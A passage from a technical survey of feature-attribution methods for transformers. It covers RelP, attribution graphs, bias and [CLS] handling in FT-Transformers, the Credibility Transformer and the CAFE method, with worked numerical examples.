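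Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients for finding circuits that match verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active directions out of many. RelP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

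By contrast, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard benchmark for the same task. Part of the difference may come from the test, since controlling a behaviour is not the same as reproducing it with the other neurons switched off.

Later work uses both RelP and the plain gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) locates neurons with ordinary attribution patching, which uses the plain gradient. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. The ranking result is partly circular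 for RelP, because RelP supplied the candidates.

### Attribution graphs

The methods described so far give each component one score for its effect on the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also score the effects of components on one another and draw them as an attribution graph. They first train a "cross-layer transcoder", a network of sparsely active features that imitates the feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes", so the substitute model's output exactly matches the original's.

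They then freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. With these fixed, a feature's input before its activation function is a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the linear routes between them, through residual connections and the value paths of attention heads. For example, a source with activation 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2. If the only other edge is −0.5, the target's input is 0.7.

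One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own word's initial. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are held fixed.

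Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The effects differed most in size, which they suspect is due to the frozen divisors. This fits the earlier evidence that freezing the divisor is more reliable for finding important components than for measuring their contributions.

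Anthropic's researchers call the graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but doesn't show how the model recognised the correct option. Error nodes can also hide the origin of a behaviour, and the graphs leave out inactive features, even when the behaviour depends on their being suppressed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models.

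### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the missing explanation. A match score is a dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of the residual stream once the normalisation is linearised. If features $i$ with directions $d_i$ and activations $a_i$ make up the stream at the query position, and features $j$ do so at the key position, the score is, up to its fixed scale,

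$$z=\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,d_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_j,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term credits a pair of features. A query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 contribute 3 if their interaction weight is 0.5. AttnLRP would split this credit between the two sides, but here it stays with the pair, at the cost of many more scores to inspect.

They also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph. To keep this manageable, they use features of the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The drawback is that effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

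In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads respond to features for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally". Suppressing these features on the key side alone made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

These scores explain the match score $z$, but not the attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' match scores. With two tokens, a match score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the other token's score is 0, but only 0.05 if the other token's score is 6. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how tokens compete for attention still requires manual inspection.

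### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) passes a vector back through the model instead of finished scores. The vector starts as the output matrix's row for the chosen word, and a component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives at its layer. LTP needs neither a second prompt nor trained features.

Jantsch and colleagues give the value path of each attention head a weight of ½ and the query and key paths ¼ each, and use AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax. AttnLRP's repeated halving produces the same weights, so the two methods treat attention in essentially the same way. The experiments don't include AttnLRP or RelP, so it is hard to tell how much LTP adds.

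On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. On long question-answering prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

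They also removed or restored the highest-ranked heads and neurons and measured the probability of the correct word. On a set of factual sentences, LTP scored 123.5 (higher is better), compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by activation size. On IOI, ranking by activation size scored highest at 92.9, followed by LTP at 86.9 and attribution patching at 84.4. LTP explains a logit rather than a probability, so it misses components that help by lowering the logits of competing words.

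On the factual sentences, the best path weights differed between tokens and components. Token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the paths that carry content, which are the values and their counterpart in the gated feed-forward layers. Component scores were best with about 20% on those paths and the rest on queries, keys and gates. This suggests that ignoring the query-key path does more harm when finding important heads and neurons than when ranking tokens.

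## Which parts of a transformer act as biases rather than inputs?

A component's score covers everything the component adds to the residual stream, including the part that is the same for every input. That fixed part comes from bias-like terms, such as learned biases, the shift in layer normalisation and the embedding of the [CLS] token. These terms don't belong to any word, pixel or column, but together they can supply a large part of the output, and complete scores have to assign that part to something.

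### Four ways to treat a bias

Take the small ReLU network from the first section, with its hidden bias of 1, and give it an output bias of 3:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-x_2+1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad f=2h_1+4h_2+3.$$

At $(2,1)$, $h_1=6$, $h_2=0$ and $f=15$. The proportional rule assigns 12 to $h_1$ and 3 to the output bias. It then splits $h_1$'s share into 12 for $x_1$, −2 for $x_2$ and 2 for the hidden bias.

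The simplest policy treats each bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. If we count these neurons, the rule of Bach and colleagues conserves relevance exactly. Of the 15 units of relevance at the output, 12 reach the hidden layer and 10 reach the inputs, while the biases receive the other 5. Another policy, which gradient × input follows by default, drops the biases' shares. The input scores stay the same, but a reader can't tell where the missing 5 units went.

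A method can also spread the biases' shares over the inputs, which makes the input scores sum to 15. Or it can add up the shares from all layers and report the total as one separate score. In a ReLU network this needs only gradients, because

$$f=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j},$$

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network.

| Policy | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Biases | Sum of input scores |
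|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra neuron in each layer | 12 | −2 | 2 and 3, in different layers | 10 |
| Drop | 12 | −2 | not reported | 10 |
| Spread equally | 14.5 | 0.5 | none left | 15 |
| Spread in proportion to the input scores | 18 | −3 | none left | 15 |
| Report separately | 12 | −2 | 5 | 10 |

Spreading gives the neatest total but makes the individual scores less reliable. In this example, equal spreading makes the score of $x_2$ positive, although $x_2$ lowered the output. Proportional spreading preserves the signs here, but it is as unstable as the proportional rule when the inputs nearly cancel.

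Spreading the bias proportionally can reverse the sign of every score. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, Richman (2026) trains networks to predict the logarithm of a motor policy's claim frequency. The output bias starts at the logarithm of the average frequency, which is about −1.43 for 0.240 claims per year. Suppose training leaves it there and one policy's columns add 0.30 in total. The output is then −1.13, or 0.324 claims per year. Spreading the bias proportionally multiplies each column's score by about −3.8, so the columns that raised the predicted frequency seem to have lowered it.

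Several methods attribute the effects of biases to the inputs. The 2020 rule of Voita and colleagues divides a function's constant term equally among its inputs, and DecompX divides every bias among the tokens. Wang and colleagues' bias back-propagation (2019) assigns the effects of biases to the input features. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), Dejl, Zhang and colleagues note that bias back-propagation works only with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. That rules out most transformers, which use smooth activations and a softmax. Their own method, CAFE, reports separate scores for the biases.

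The best argument for spreading is that a bias inside a network often has an effect only because an input switched its neuron on. At $(1,5)$, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so $f=4\cdot4+3=19$. The hidden bias now gets a score of 0 and the total bias score falls from 5 to 3, so a bias score depends on the input as well as the model.

The amount LRP leaves unexplained can also differ from the model's output at a reference input. With all inputs at zero, the example network returns $2\cdot1+3=5$. Integrated gradients with a zero reference leaves this 5 unexplained for every input, so at $(1,5)$ it divides the remaining 14 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. LRP leaves 3 and divides 16. Two explanations can therefore both account for the full output, here 19, and still disagree about how much of it came from the inputs.

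### Constants inside a transformer

An attention head's value bias is the easiest case because it adds the same vector to every token, regardless of where the head attends. The shift in layer normalisation is also the same for every token. Biases in the feed-forward layer pass through an activation function, so their effect depends on the input, as in the ReLU example. The model computes the constant left by a frozen mean from the input, although this constant looks like a bias in the formulas.

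Special tokens also act as biases. PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.nn.conv.ft_transformer_convs*, which implements a transformer for tables, stores a single learned vector for [CLS]. It copies this vector for every row of the batch and joins the copy to the row's column tokens. The copy doesn't depend on the row, so it is mathematically a bias with its own token position.

The [CLS] vector is constant only at the embedding layer. After the first attention layer, it also contains information from the other tokens. A method that stops at an upper layer and assigns relevance to [CLS] therefore mixes the contribution of the constant with that of the real inputs. The method has to continue down to the embedding layer to separate them.

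In a GPT-style model, tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the first token's vector in every layer depends only on its own embedding. If every text starts with the same marker, the marker's key and value in each layer are the same for every text. Each head can add this value as a bias, scaled by its attention weight on the marker.

The first token may also be nearly constant when the first word varies. Baroni and colleagues found that its vector in GPT-2 medium grows to a length of about 3,600. Adding a vector of length 50 to it then turns it by less than one degree. Layer normalisation removes the length, so later layers compute the token's keys and values from almost the same direction each time. If this direction is also similar for different first words, the token is close to a constant for all texts.

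A constant token can greatly change a head's output while adding almost nothing to it. The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token holds anything useful for that head. The head can then put most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's heads often do this. With the attention weights frozen, such a token scores close to zero even if it greatly reduces the head's output, like token B in the earlier example.

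Some designs add such constants deliberately. Richman's larger models include optional "sink tokens", learned tokens that absorb attention, and a learned table of numbers that the model adds to the match scores. When the attention weights are frozen, that table always gets an attribution score of zero because it affects only where the heads attend.

Explanations of text, such as those by Chefer and colleagues, often leave special tokens out of the final list of scores. This amounts to the drop policy, which is reasonable for a heatmap over words. If the scores are supposed to account for the logit, the special tokens' share should go into the bias score instead.

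### How a table becomes tokens

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced the FT-Transformer, which most of the work on explaining tabular transformers uses. "FT" stands for feature tokeniser, the layer that turns each column into a vector. For a numeric column $j$ with value $x_j$, it computes

$$T_j=x_jw_j+b_j,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned vectors that belong to that column. For a categorical column, the tokeniser looks up a learned vector for the category and adds $b_j$. The model then puts [CLS] in front of the column tokens and applies its transformer layers. A normalisation, a ReLU and a linear layer turn the final [CLS] vector into the prediction.

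The column biases $b_j$ are present whatever the table contains. The documentation of PyTrial, another software package with an FT-Transformer, describes the bias as a trainable vector that the tokeniser adds "regardless of feature value". Users can switch this bias off, so anyone computing a bias score has to check the setting.

Without $b_j$, a numeric column with the value zero would produce a zero vector. Its value would contribute nothing, and its match score with every query would be zero if the keys had no bias. With $b_j$, the column can still receive attention and add to the output. Gorishniy and colleagues removed the biases, retuned the model and concluded that the biases are necessary for good performance. But the difference can be small. On Higgs, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, accuracy averaged over 15 runs was 72.9% with the biases and 72.7% without them.

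The prediction depends only on the final [CLS] vector, so only the [CLS] embedding, which is a constant, can reach it through residual connections alone. Information from a column must pass through at least one attention layer. Text classifiers that predict from [CLS] have the same structure, but most language models don't, because they predict the next word from the vector of an actual word.

The placement of normalisation also matters for the first layer. Gorishniy and colleagues use a pre-norm design but had to remove the first normalisation to get good performance, so the tokeniser's output enters the first attention layer without rescaling. PyTorch Frame builds its version from PyTorch's standard encoder layer, which is post-norm by default, so its first attention layer also receives unnormalised tokens. From there on, the two versions need their normalisation rules in different places.

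### One prediction, worked by hand

Let the vectors have a single component, and consider a table with two numeric columns. Their values are 2 and −1, with weights $w$ of 1 and 0.5 and biases $b$ of 0.2 and 0.1. The tokens are

$$T_1=2\cdot1+0.2=2.2,\qquad T_2=-1\cdot0.5+0.1=-0.4.$$

The [CLS] embedding is 0.5. It attends to itself with weight 0.2 and to the two columns with weights 0.5 and 0.3. The value and output matrices leave each number unchanged, and the residual connection adds the original 0.5. The new [CLS] vector is

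$$0.5+0.2\cdot0.5+0.5\cdot2.2+0.3\cdot(-0.4)=1.58.$$

To keep the example short, the model uses this number as its prediction. With frozen attention weights, each part has a definite source.

| Source | Through attention | Through the residual connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First column, $x=2$ | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second column, $x=-1$ | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Tokeniser biases | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
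| [CLS] embedding | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1.08 | 0.50 | 1.58 |

The two bias-like sources supply 0.73, or 46% of the output. The two columns' scores sum to only 0.85, so a reader who saw only these scores might think the method had lost relevance. Spreading the 0.73 equally over the columns would change their scores to 1.365 and 0.215, turning the second from negative to positive.

Software written for text usually traces scores back only as far as the tokens. It would give the first column's token 1.10 and the second's −0.12, because each token includes its own bias. This mild form of spreading has some justification, since $b_1$ belongs to the first column. But the bias's part of the score doesn't reflect the column's value. A customer who wants to know why their income affected a decision needs the score without the bias, which is 1.00.

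AttnLRP's halving at attention products would give the constants an even larger share. The columns would get only 0.50 and −0.075 through their values, while the 0.50 that reaches [CLS] through the residual connection would not be halved. In an FT-Transformer, every route to the columns passes through this halving.

In a second layer, the attention weight from [CLS] to itself no longer measures the constant's share. If that weight is 0.4 and the values again pass unchanged, [CLS] receives $0.4\cdot1.58=0.632$ from itself, of which 0.292 comes from bias-like terms and 0.34 from the two columns. The column tokens also attended to [CLS] in the first layer, so they now carry some of the constant too.

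### Where the analogy with a bias fails

A bias in a linear model contributes the same amount to every prediction. The bias share of a transformer doesn't. Suppose that in another row, [CLS] attends to itself with weight 0.6 and to the columns with weights 0.3 and 0.1. The learned vectors are the same as before, but the bias share rises from 0.73 to

$$0.5+0.6\cdot0.5+0.3\cdot0.2+0.1\cdot0.1=0.87.$$

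Depending on the attention weights, it can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 in this model.

The columns cause this variation because their values determine the keys, so part of each bias score is an effect of the columns. If the average bias share over the training data were 0.80, we could report 0.80 as the constant. The remaining −0.07 in the first row and +0.07 in the second would be effects of attention, which should be attributed to the columns jointly. To divide these effects among single columns, we would again face the problem of scoring queries and keys.

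The same problem also appears when a column's value is zero. If we set the second column to 0 and keep the attention weights fixed, its score is exactly zero and its token is just the bias of 0.1. The token still receives 30% of the attention, and the output is 1.73. If we remove the token, the other two weights grow to 0.286 and 0.714, and the output rises to 2.21. The column's presence therefore lowers the output by 0.48, which its score does not reflect.

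Whether this counts as an error depends on what "removing a feature" means. Perturbation tests on tables usually replace a value with a reference value and leave the token in place. If the column is already at its reference value, the replacement changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct. The 0.48 is the effect of having the column in the table at all, which concerns the model's design rather than this row.

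Preprocessing determines what zero means. Gorishniy and colleagues standardised the columns of two datasets, so zero is the column's mean, and used raw values for a third. For the others they used a quantile transformation, which maps values by rank. Zero is then the median if the target is a normal distribution, or the smallest value in the data if the target is the range from 0 to 1.

Changing a column's zero point shifts credit between that column and the bias. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from the first column and adding its weight to its bias gives $x=1$ and $b=1.2$. The token is still 2.2 and the model's predictions don't change, but the column's score falls from 1.00 to 0.50 and the bias share rises from 0.73 to 1.23. This is another example of scores depending on how a network is written, which Sundararajan and colleagues criticised in LRP. The scores are still useful if the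 explanation names the reference value, such as "compared with an average income", because "the contribution of income" is unclear without one.

Categories have no natural zero. Suppose the lookup vectors for fuel type are 0.5 for petrol and −0.1 for diesel, with a column bias of 0.3. The tokens are then 0.8 and 0.2, the same as in a model with lookup vectors of 0.8 and 0.2 and no bias. With an attention weight of 0.5, petrol scores 0.25 in the first model and 0.40 in the second. Both models have the same training loss, apart from any penalty on large weights, so the division between category and bias is largely accidental.

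Only differences between categories are well defined. In both versions, petrol scores 0.30 more than diesel. Dejl and colleagues consider zero a reasonable reference for categorical data, but also accept the most common category or a domain-specific base category. Judging by this example, using a category as the reference is safer. With petrol as the base category, petrol scores 0 and diesel −0.30, regardless of how the model divides its tokens into lookup vectors and biases.

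For numeric columns, Dejl and colleagues prefer zero to the mean or median because a network with all its biases removed then outputs zero, so the scores explain every departure from that output. They concede that a row of zeros may be unlike any real row. In an FT-Transformer, standardising the numeric columns can remove much of this conflict, since it makes zero the mean.

### A [CLS] token that holds the average

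In most models, the [CLS] embedding is a constant with no particular meaning. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2024) train it to have a specific meaning in *The Credibility Transformer*. Their model predicts how many claims a motor insurance policy will have per year, and is named after credibility theory, which actuaries use to combine a customer's own record with the average of all customers.

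In the classical formula, a record of $n$ years gets the weight $n/(n+k)$, where $k$ depends on how much customers differ from one another, and the average gets the rest. With $k=8$, two years of data have a weight of 0.2. If the driver had one claim in those two years and the average is 0.0735 claims per year, the estimate is $0.2\cdot0.5+0.8\cdot0.0735=0.159$ claims per year.

Richman and colleagues add a random switch to training. In 90% of the training steps, the model predicts from the [CLS] vector after attention, as usual. In the other 10%, it predicts from a version of [CLS] that has skipped attention and contains no information about the policy. The best possible prediction in those steps is the average of all policies, so [CLS] learns to encode that average. The model doesn't use the switch after training.

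The result was checked on French motor insurance data with nine columns and about 610,000 policies for training. When forced to use the version without attention, the trained model predicted 7.35% for every policy, which is the average claim frequency in the training data. This confirms that the constant has the intended meaning.

They then interpret attention as a credibility formula. If $P$ is the weight that [CLS] gives itself, the attention output is

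$$P\,v_{\mathrm{CLS}}+(1-P)\,v_{\mathrm{columns}},$$

where $v_{\mathrm{columns}}$ is the weighted average of the columns' values. In one trained model, $P$ averaged about 6.5% over the test policies and ranged from 0 to about 12.5%. Richman and colleagues conclude that the model puts little weight on the average and a lot on the policy's own data, as they expect for a large portfolio.

This formula describes the attention output correctly, but $P$ is not the bias share of the prediction, because the residual connection adds the [CLS] embedding again at full weight, whatever $P$ is. In the worked example above, where $P$ is 0.2, [CLS] supplies 0.10 through attention but 0.60 in total, which is 38% of the output.

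The columns' side of the formula also contains constants. The model attaches a learned position vector to each column, and these vectors are the same for every policy because the columns always come in the same order. Richman and colleagues nevertheless count them as information about the individual policy. The queries, keys and values also have biases.

Even $P=1$ would not give the average prediction. The [CLS] vector would then be the sum of its embedding and its value, plus the feed-forward layer's output for that sum, whereas the version that predicts 7.35% contains only the feed-forward output for the value. Measuring how much of a prediction comes from the constant would require propagating scores through the whole model, but the paper reports only attention weights.

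The training method improves accuracy slightly. In a larger version of the model, the average test loss was 23.670 with the switch set to 98% and 23.689 without it, in units of one hundredth of the Poisson deviance, a common measure of error for counts. The standard deviations between training runs were 0.032 and 0.044, so the difference is within the noise for a single model. Averaging the predictions of several runs gave losses of 23.577 with the switch and 23.607 without it. The main benefit for explanations is that an insurer can now state what part of the bias means.

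A natural way to explain a prediction is to start from the 7.35% and give each column a share of the difference. For a policy with a predicted frequency of 12%, the columns would have to account for a factor of 1.63, or 0.49 on the logarithmic scale. Integrated gradients needs an actual input to start from, but the 7.35% comes from a route that skips attention rather than from a reference row, and no row of the table is certain to produce that prediction.

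*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) keeps this encoder and its [CLS] token, which it describes as a credibility-weighted average of individual and population information, and adds a component that encodes claims information. In-context learning generally means that a model is given examples with known outcomes when it makes a prediction. A full account of the prediction would need a third kind of score for these examples, because they are neither columns of the policy in question nor constants of the model.

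Richman's 2026 models use ordinary [CLS] tokens again. He describes them as "trainable global parameters" that correspond to no column, and puts the average claim frequency into the initial output bias instead. Using several [CLS] tokens, as some of his models do, lowered the best test loss only from 0.29085 to 0.29078 on the full training set of about four million rows. Other versions give each layer extra value vectors for the columns but set them to zero for [CLS], so that the added capacity depends on the policy's data.

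These models also sort every numeric column into bins and look up a vector for each bin. All columns are therefore categorical, and each score depends on the choice of a base category. The change from the 2024 design also affects how a method should define its bias score, because both designs store an average claim frequency as a constant, but in different places. One stores it in the [CLS] embedding, and the other initially stores it in the output bias. A method that counts learned biases but treats [CLS] as an input would report this average as a token's contribution in the first case and as a bias in the second.

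## How does the CAFE method carry scores through an FT-Transformer?

CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) scores the positive and negative effects of each column separately. It also gives a separate score for the effect of bias-like terms, including the [CLS] embedding. Dejl and colleagues presented the method at the FAccT conference in June 2025, with rules for plain feed-forward networks and an adaptation to the FT-Transformer.

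### Inputs that cancel inside a neuron

The motivating example is a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack. The input $x_1$ records chest pain. The input $x_2$ records that the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause less likely. The neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2).$$

For a patient with both symptoms, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the output is zero. The slope is also zero, so gradient × input gives both symptoms a score of zero, even though the output would be 0.9 without the second symptom. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the weighted sum is negative along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

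Dejl and colleagues define this by removing one set of features and recording that set's effect on the output, then removing a second set as well and recording its further effect. The first set counteracts the second if the two effects have opposite signs, and the size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two effects, ignoring signs. Here $x_2$ has an effect of −0.9 and, once it is removed, $x_1$ has an effect of 0.9, so $x_2$ counteracts $x_1$ by 0.9. But $x_1$ doesn't counteract $x_2$, because the output is already zero and removing $x_1$ first doesn't change it. Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other.

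### Two running totals

CAFE starts with a modified forward pass in which every neuron carries two non-negative numbers, a positive total $s^+$ and a negative total $s^-$. At the input they record how far a feature lies above or below its reference value:

$$s_i^+=\max(x_i-x'_i,\,0),\qquad s_i^-=\max(x'_i-x_i,\,0).$$

A linear layer splits its weights and biases by sign. With $w^+=\max(w,0)$ and $w^-=\max(-w,0)$, and the same for biases, the totals become

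$$s_j^+=\sum_i\big(s_i^+w_{ij}^+ + s_i^-w_{ij}^-\big)+b_j^+,\qquad s_j^-=\sum_i\big(s_i^+w_{ij}^- + s_i^-w_{ij}^+\big)+b_j^-.$$

A negative total that meets a negative weight therefore becomes positive. In the heart-attack neuron, the totals before the ReLU are 0.9 and 1.

The difference $s^+-s^-$ always equals the neuron's value minus its reference value. CAFE gets the reference values by running the reference input through a copy of the network without biases. In the example, the reference input is zero, so the reference values are also zero and the difference, 0.9 − 1, equals the neuron's sum of −0.1.

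### What happens at an activation function

An activation function $\phi$ receives the two totals, $P$ and $N$. Let $r$ be its reference input and $z=r+P-N$ its actual input. Its output changes by $\phi(z)-\phi(r)$, but the positive and negative inputs might each have had a much larger effect alone. CAFE calculates one set of scores that includes these cancelled effects and another that leaves them out, then mixes the two.

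The version with cancelled effects consists of "peak flows". CAFE assigns the observed change to whichever side is larger, $P$ or $N$. It then adds the cancelled effect

$$U=\max\big([\phi(r+P)-\phi(h)]^+,\ [\phi(l)-\phi(r-N)]^+\big)$$

to both sides, once as a positive and once as a negative contribution. Here $h$ is the larger and $l$ the smaller of $r$ and $z$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Because $U$ enters with both signs, it doesn't alter the net change. For the heart-attack neuron, the observed change is 0 and $U=0.9$, so chest pain gets 0.9 and the second symptom gets −0.9.

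Activation functions that fall in places need a second term. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and then climbs back towards zero as they become more negative. A negative input can therefore raise the output, and a positive input can lower it. CAFE calculates

$$V=\max\big([\phi(h)-\phi(r+P)]^+,\ [\phi(r-N)-\phi(l)]^+\big)$$

and adds it to both of these crossed effects.

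The version without cancelled effects consists of "linear flows". To calculate them, CAFE draws a straight line from the reference point to the actual point, multiplies $P$ and $N$ by its slope, and caps each result at the corresponding peak flow. The user chooses a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, and the final flow is $(1-c)$ times the linear flow plus $c$ times the peak flow.

Dejl and colleagues illustrate the rule with a GELU whose reference input is 0. Positive inputs of 0.5 and negative inputs of −1.5 combine to −1, which gives an output of −0.159.

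| Flow | Peak | Linear | Mixed, $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs raise the output | 0.346 | 0.079 | 0.213 |
| Negative inputs raise the output | 0.058 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Positive inputs lower the output | 0.058 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Negative inputs lower the output | 0.504 | 0.238 | 0.371 |
| Net change | −0.159 | −0.159 | −0.159 |

The positive inputs alone would have raised the output by 0.346. The negative inputs cancelled that rise and lowered the output by a further 0.159, a total effect of 0.504. The 0.058 arises because GELU's output rises back towards zero as its input falls from −1 to −1.5, where the output is −0.100.

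The cap on the linear flows matters when large inputs nearly cancel. Take $\mathrm{GELU}(50x_1-51x_2)$ with reference (1, 1) and input (2, 2). The sum falls from −1 to −2, and the output rises by only 0.113. A straight line through the two points gives $x_1$ a score of −5.66 and $x_2$ a score of 5.77, although lowering the sum from −1 can't raise the output by more than 0.159. With $c=0$, CAFE cuts these scores to −0.05 and 0.16, which still sum to 0.113. With $c=1$, $x_1$ also gets a positive score of 49.16, because increasing $x_1$ alone would raise the output to 49.

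### The choice of $c$

For an active ReLU neuron, CAFE gives a score of $P$ to the positive inputs and $-N$ to the negative inputs, whatever the value of $c$. For an inactive one, the scores are $cP$ and $-cP$. This affects how the scores behave near the threshold, for example when $x_1=1$ and a small change in $x_2$ switches on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$.

| Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_2=-1.01$, output 0 | $x_2=-0.99$, output 0.01 |
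|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or CAFE with $c=0$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and −0.99 |
| CAFE with $c=0.5$ | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −0.99 |
| CAFE with $c=1$ | 1 and −1 | 1 and −0.99 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.505 and −0.495 |

Only $c=1$ and the Shapley values avoid the jump. With $c=0.5$, the jump is half as large as with the gradient, and the scores match the Shapley values when the neuron is off but not when it is on.

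Dejl and colleagues recommend $c=0.5$ when the user has no preference, because at $c=1$ the cancelled effects can overshadow the ones that reached the output. A user can choose different values for different layers, for instance to ignore conflicts in early layers.

The guarantee about conflicts applies only to $c=1$. Dejl and colleagues call a method "locally conflict-aware" if, at every neuron, it gives a counteracted feature a score at least as large as the conflict and the opposing features scores of the opposite sign. They prove that CAFE has this property in plain feed-forward networks with ReLU and a zero reference. At the recommended setting, chest pain in the first example gets 0.45, half of the 0.9 that the property requires.

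### From the output back to columns and biases

The forward pass produces totals $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the chosen output, but it doesn't record which feature each part came from. CAFE recovers this with a backward pass. It holds the ratios of output to input flow at each activation function constant, so both totals become linear functions of the features and biases. The score of each feature is then its distance from the reference times a derivative:

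$$s_i^+=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S^+}{\partial x_i},\qquad s_i^-=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S^-}{\partial x_i}.$$

CAFE gives each bias a positive and a negative score in the same way and adds these up over all layers. It also reports a conflict score for the whole prediction, which is the smaller of the features' total positive and total negative scores.

Dejl and colleagues show the result on a small part of a network that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. One neuron lowers the predicted risk for younger patients and for elective (planned) admissions. A second neuron raises the risk when blood oxygen is low, but greater age and an elective admission can switch it off. The patient in the example had low oxygen, but the second neuron was off.

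| Source | CAFE, $c=0$: positive / negative | CAFE, $c=1$: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 0 / 0 | 0.42 / 0 |
| Age | 0.54 / 0 | 0.54 / 0.27 |
| Elective admission | 0 / 0.60 | 0 / 0.75 |
| Biases | 0 / 0.70 | 0 / 0.70 |
| Net total | −0.76 | −0.76 |

With $c=1$, low oxygen gets 0.42, and age and the elective admission share the −0.42 that cancels it. Age now gets both a positive and a negative score, because it raises the risk through one neuron and suppresses the effect of low oxygen in the other. CAFE combines these into a score of 0.27. LRP and integrated gradients give age 0.54 and low oxygen zero, because they do not count the cancelled effect in the inactive neuron.

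Combining an input's positive and negative scores can hide a conflict between them. The first version of the paper, *CAFE* (2023), uses a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One such network is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. At (1, 1), CAFE with $c=1$ gives each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and gives the bias a score of 1. Each input's combined score is therefore zero, as it is with gradient methods. Dejl and colleagues use combined scores when they compare CAFE with other methods, so those comparisons don't measure the benefit of keeping positive and negative scores separate.

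### Five changes for the FT-Transformer

The adaptation leaves the activation rule alone and turns most of the other operations into linear layers.

| Part of the model | How CAFE handles it |
|---|---|
| Feature tokeniser | Like an input layer; a column's score is the sum over the components of its vector |
| [CLS] embedding | As a bias vector |
| Residual connection | Carries both totals through the block, then adds them to the totals from before the block |
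| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant |
| Layer normalisation | Holds the mean and the variance constant |

If a residual connection adds a skip signal of 5 to a block output of −4.9, the positive total is 5 and the negative total is 4.9. CAFE never divides by the sum of the two signals, 0.1, so it needs no stabiliser. If the network then multiplies that sum by 10, the scores are 50 and −49, which match both the proportional rule's scores and the leave-one-out effects.

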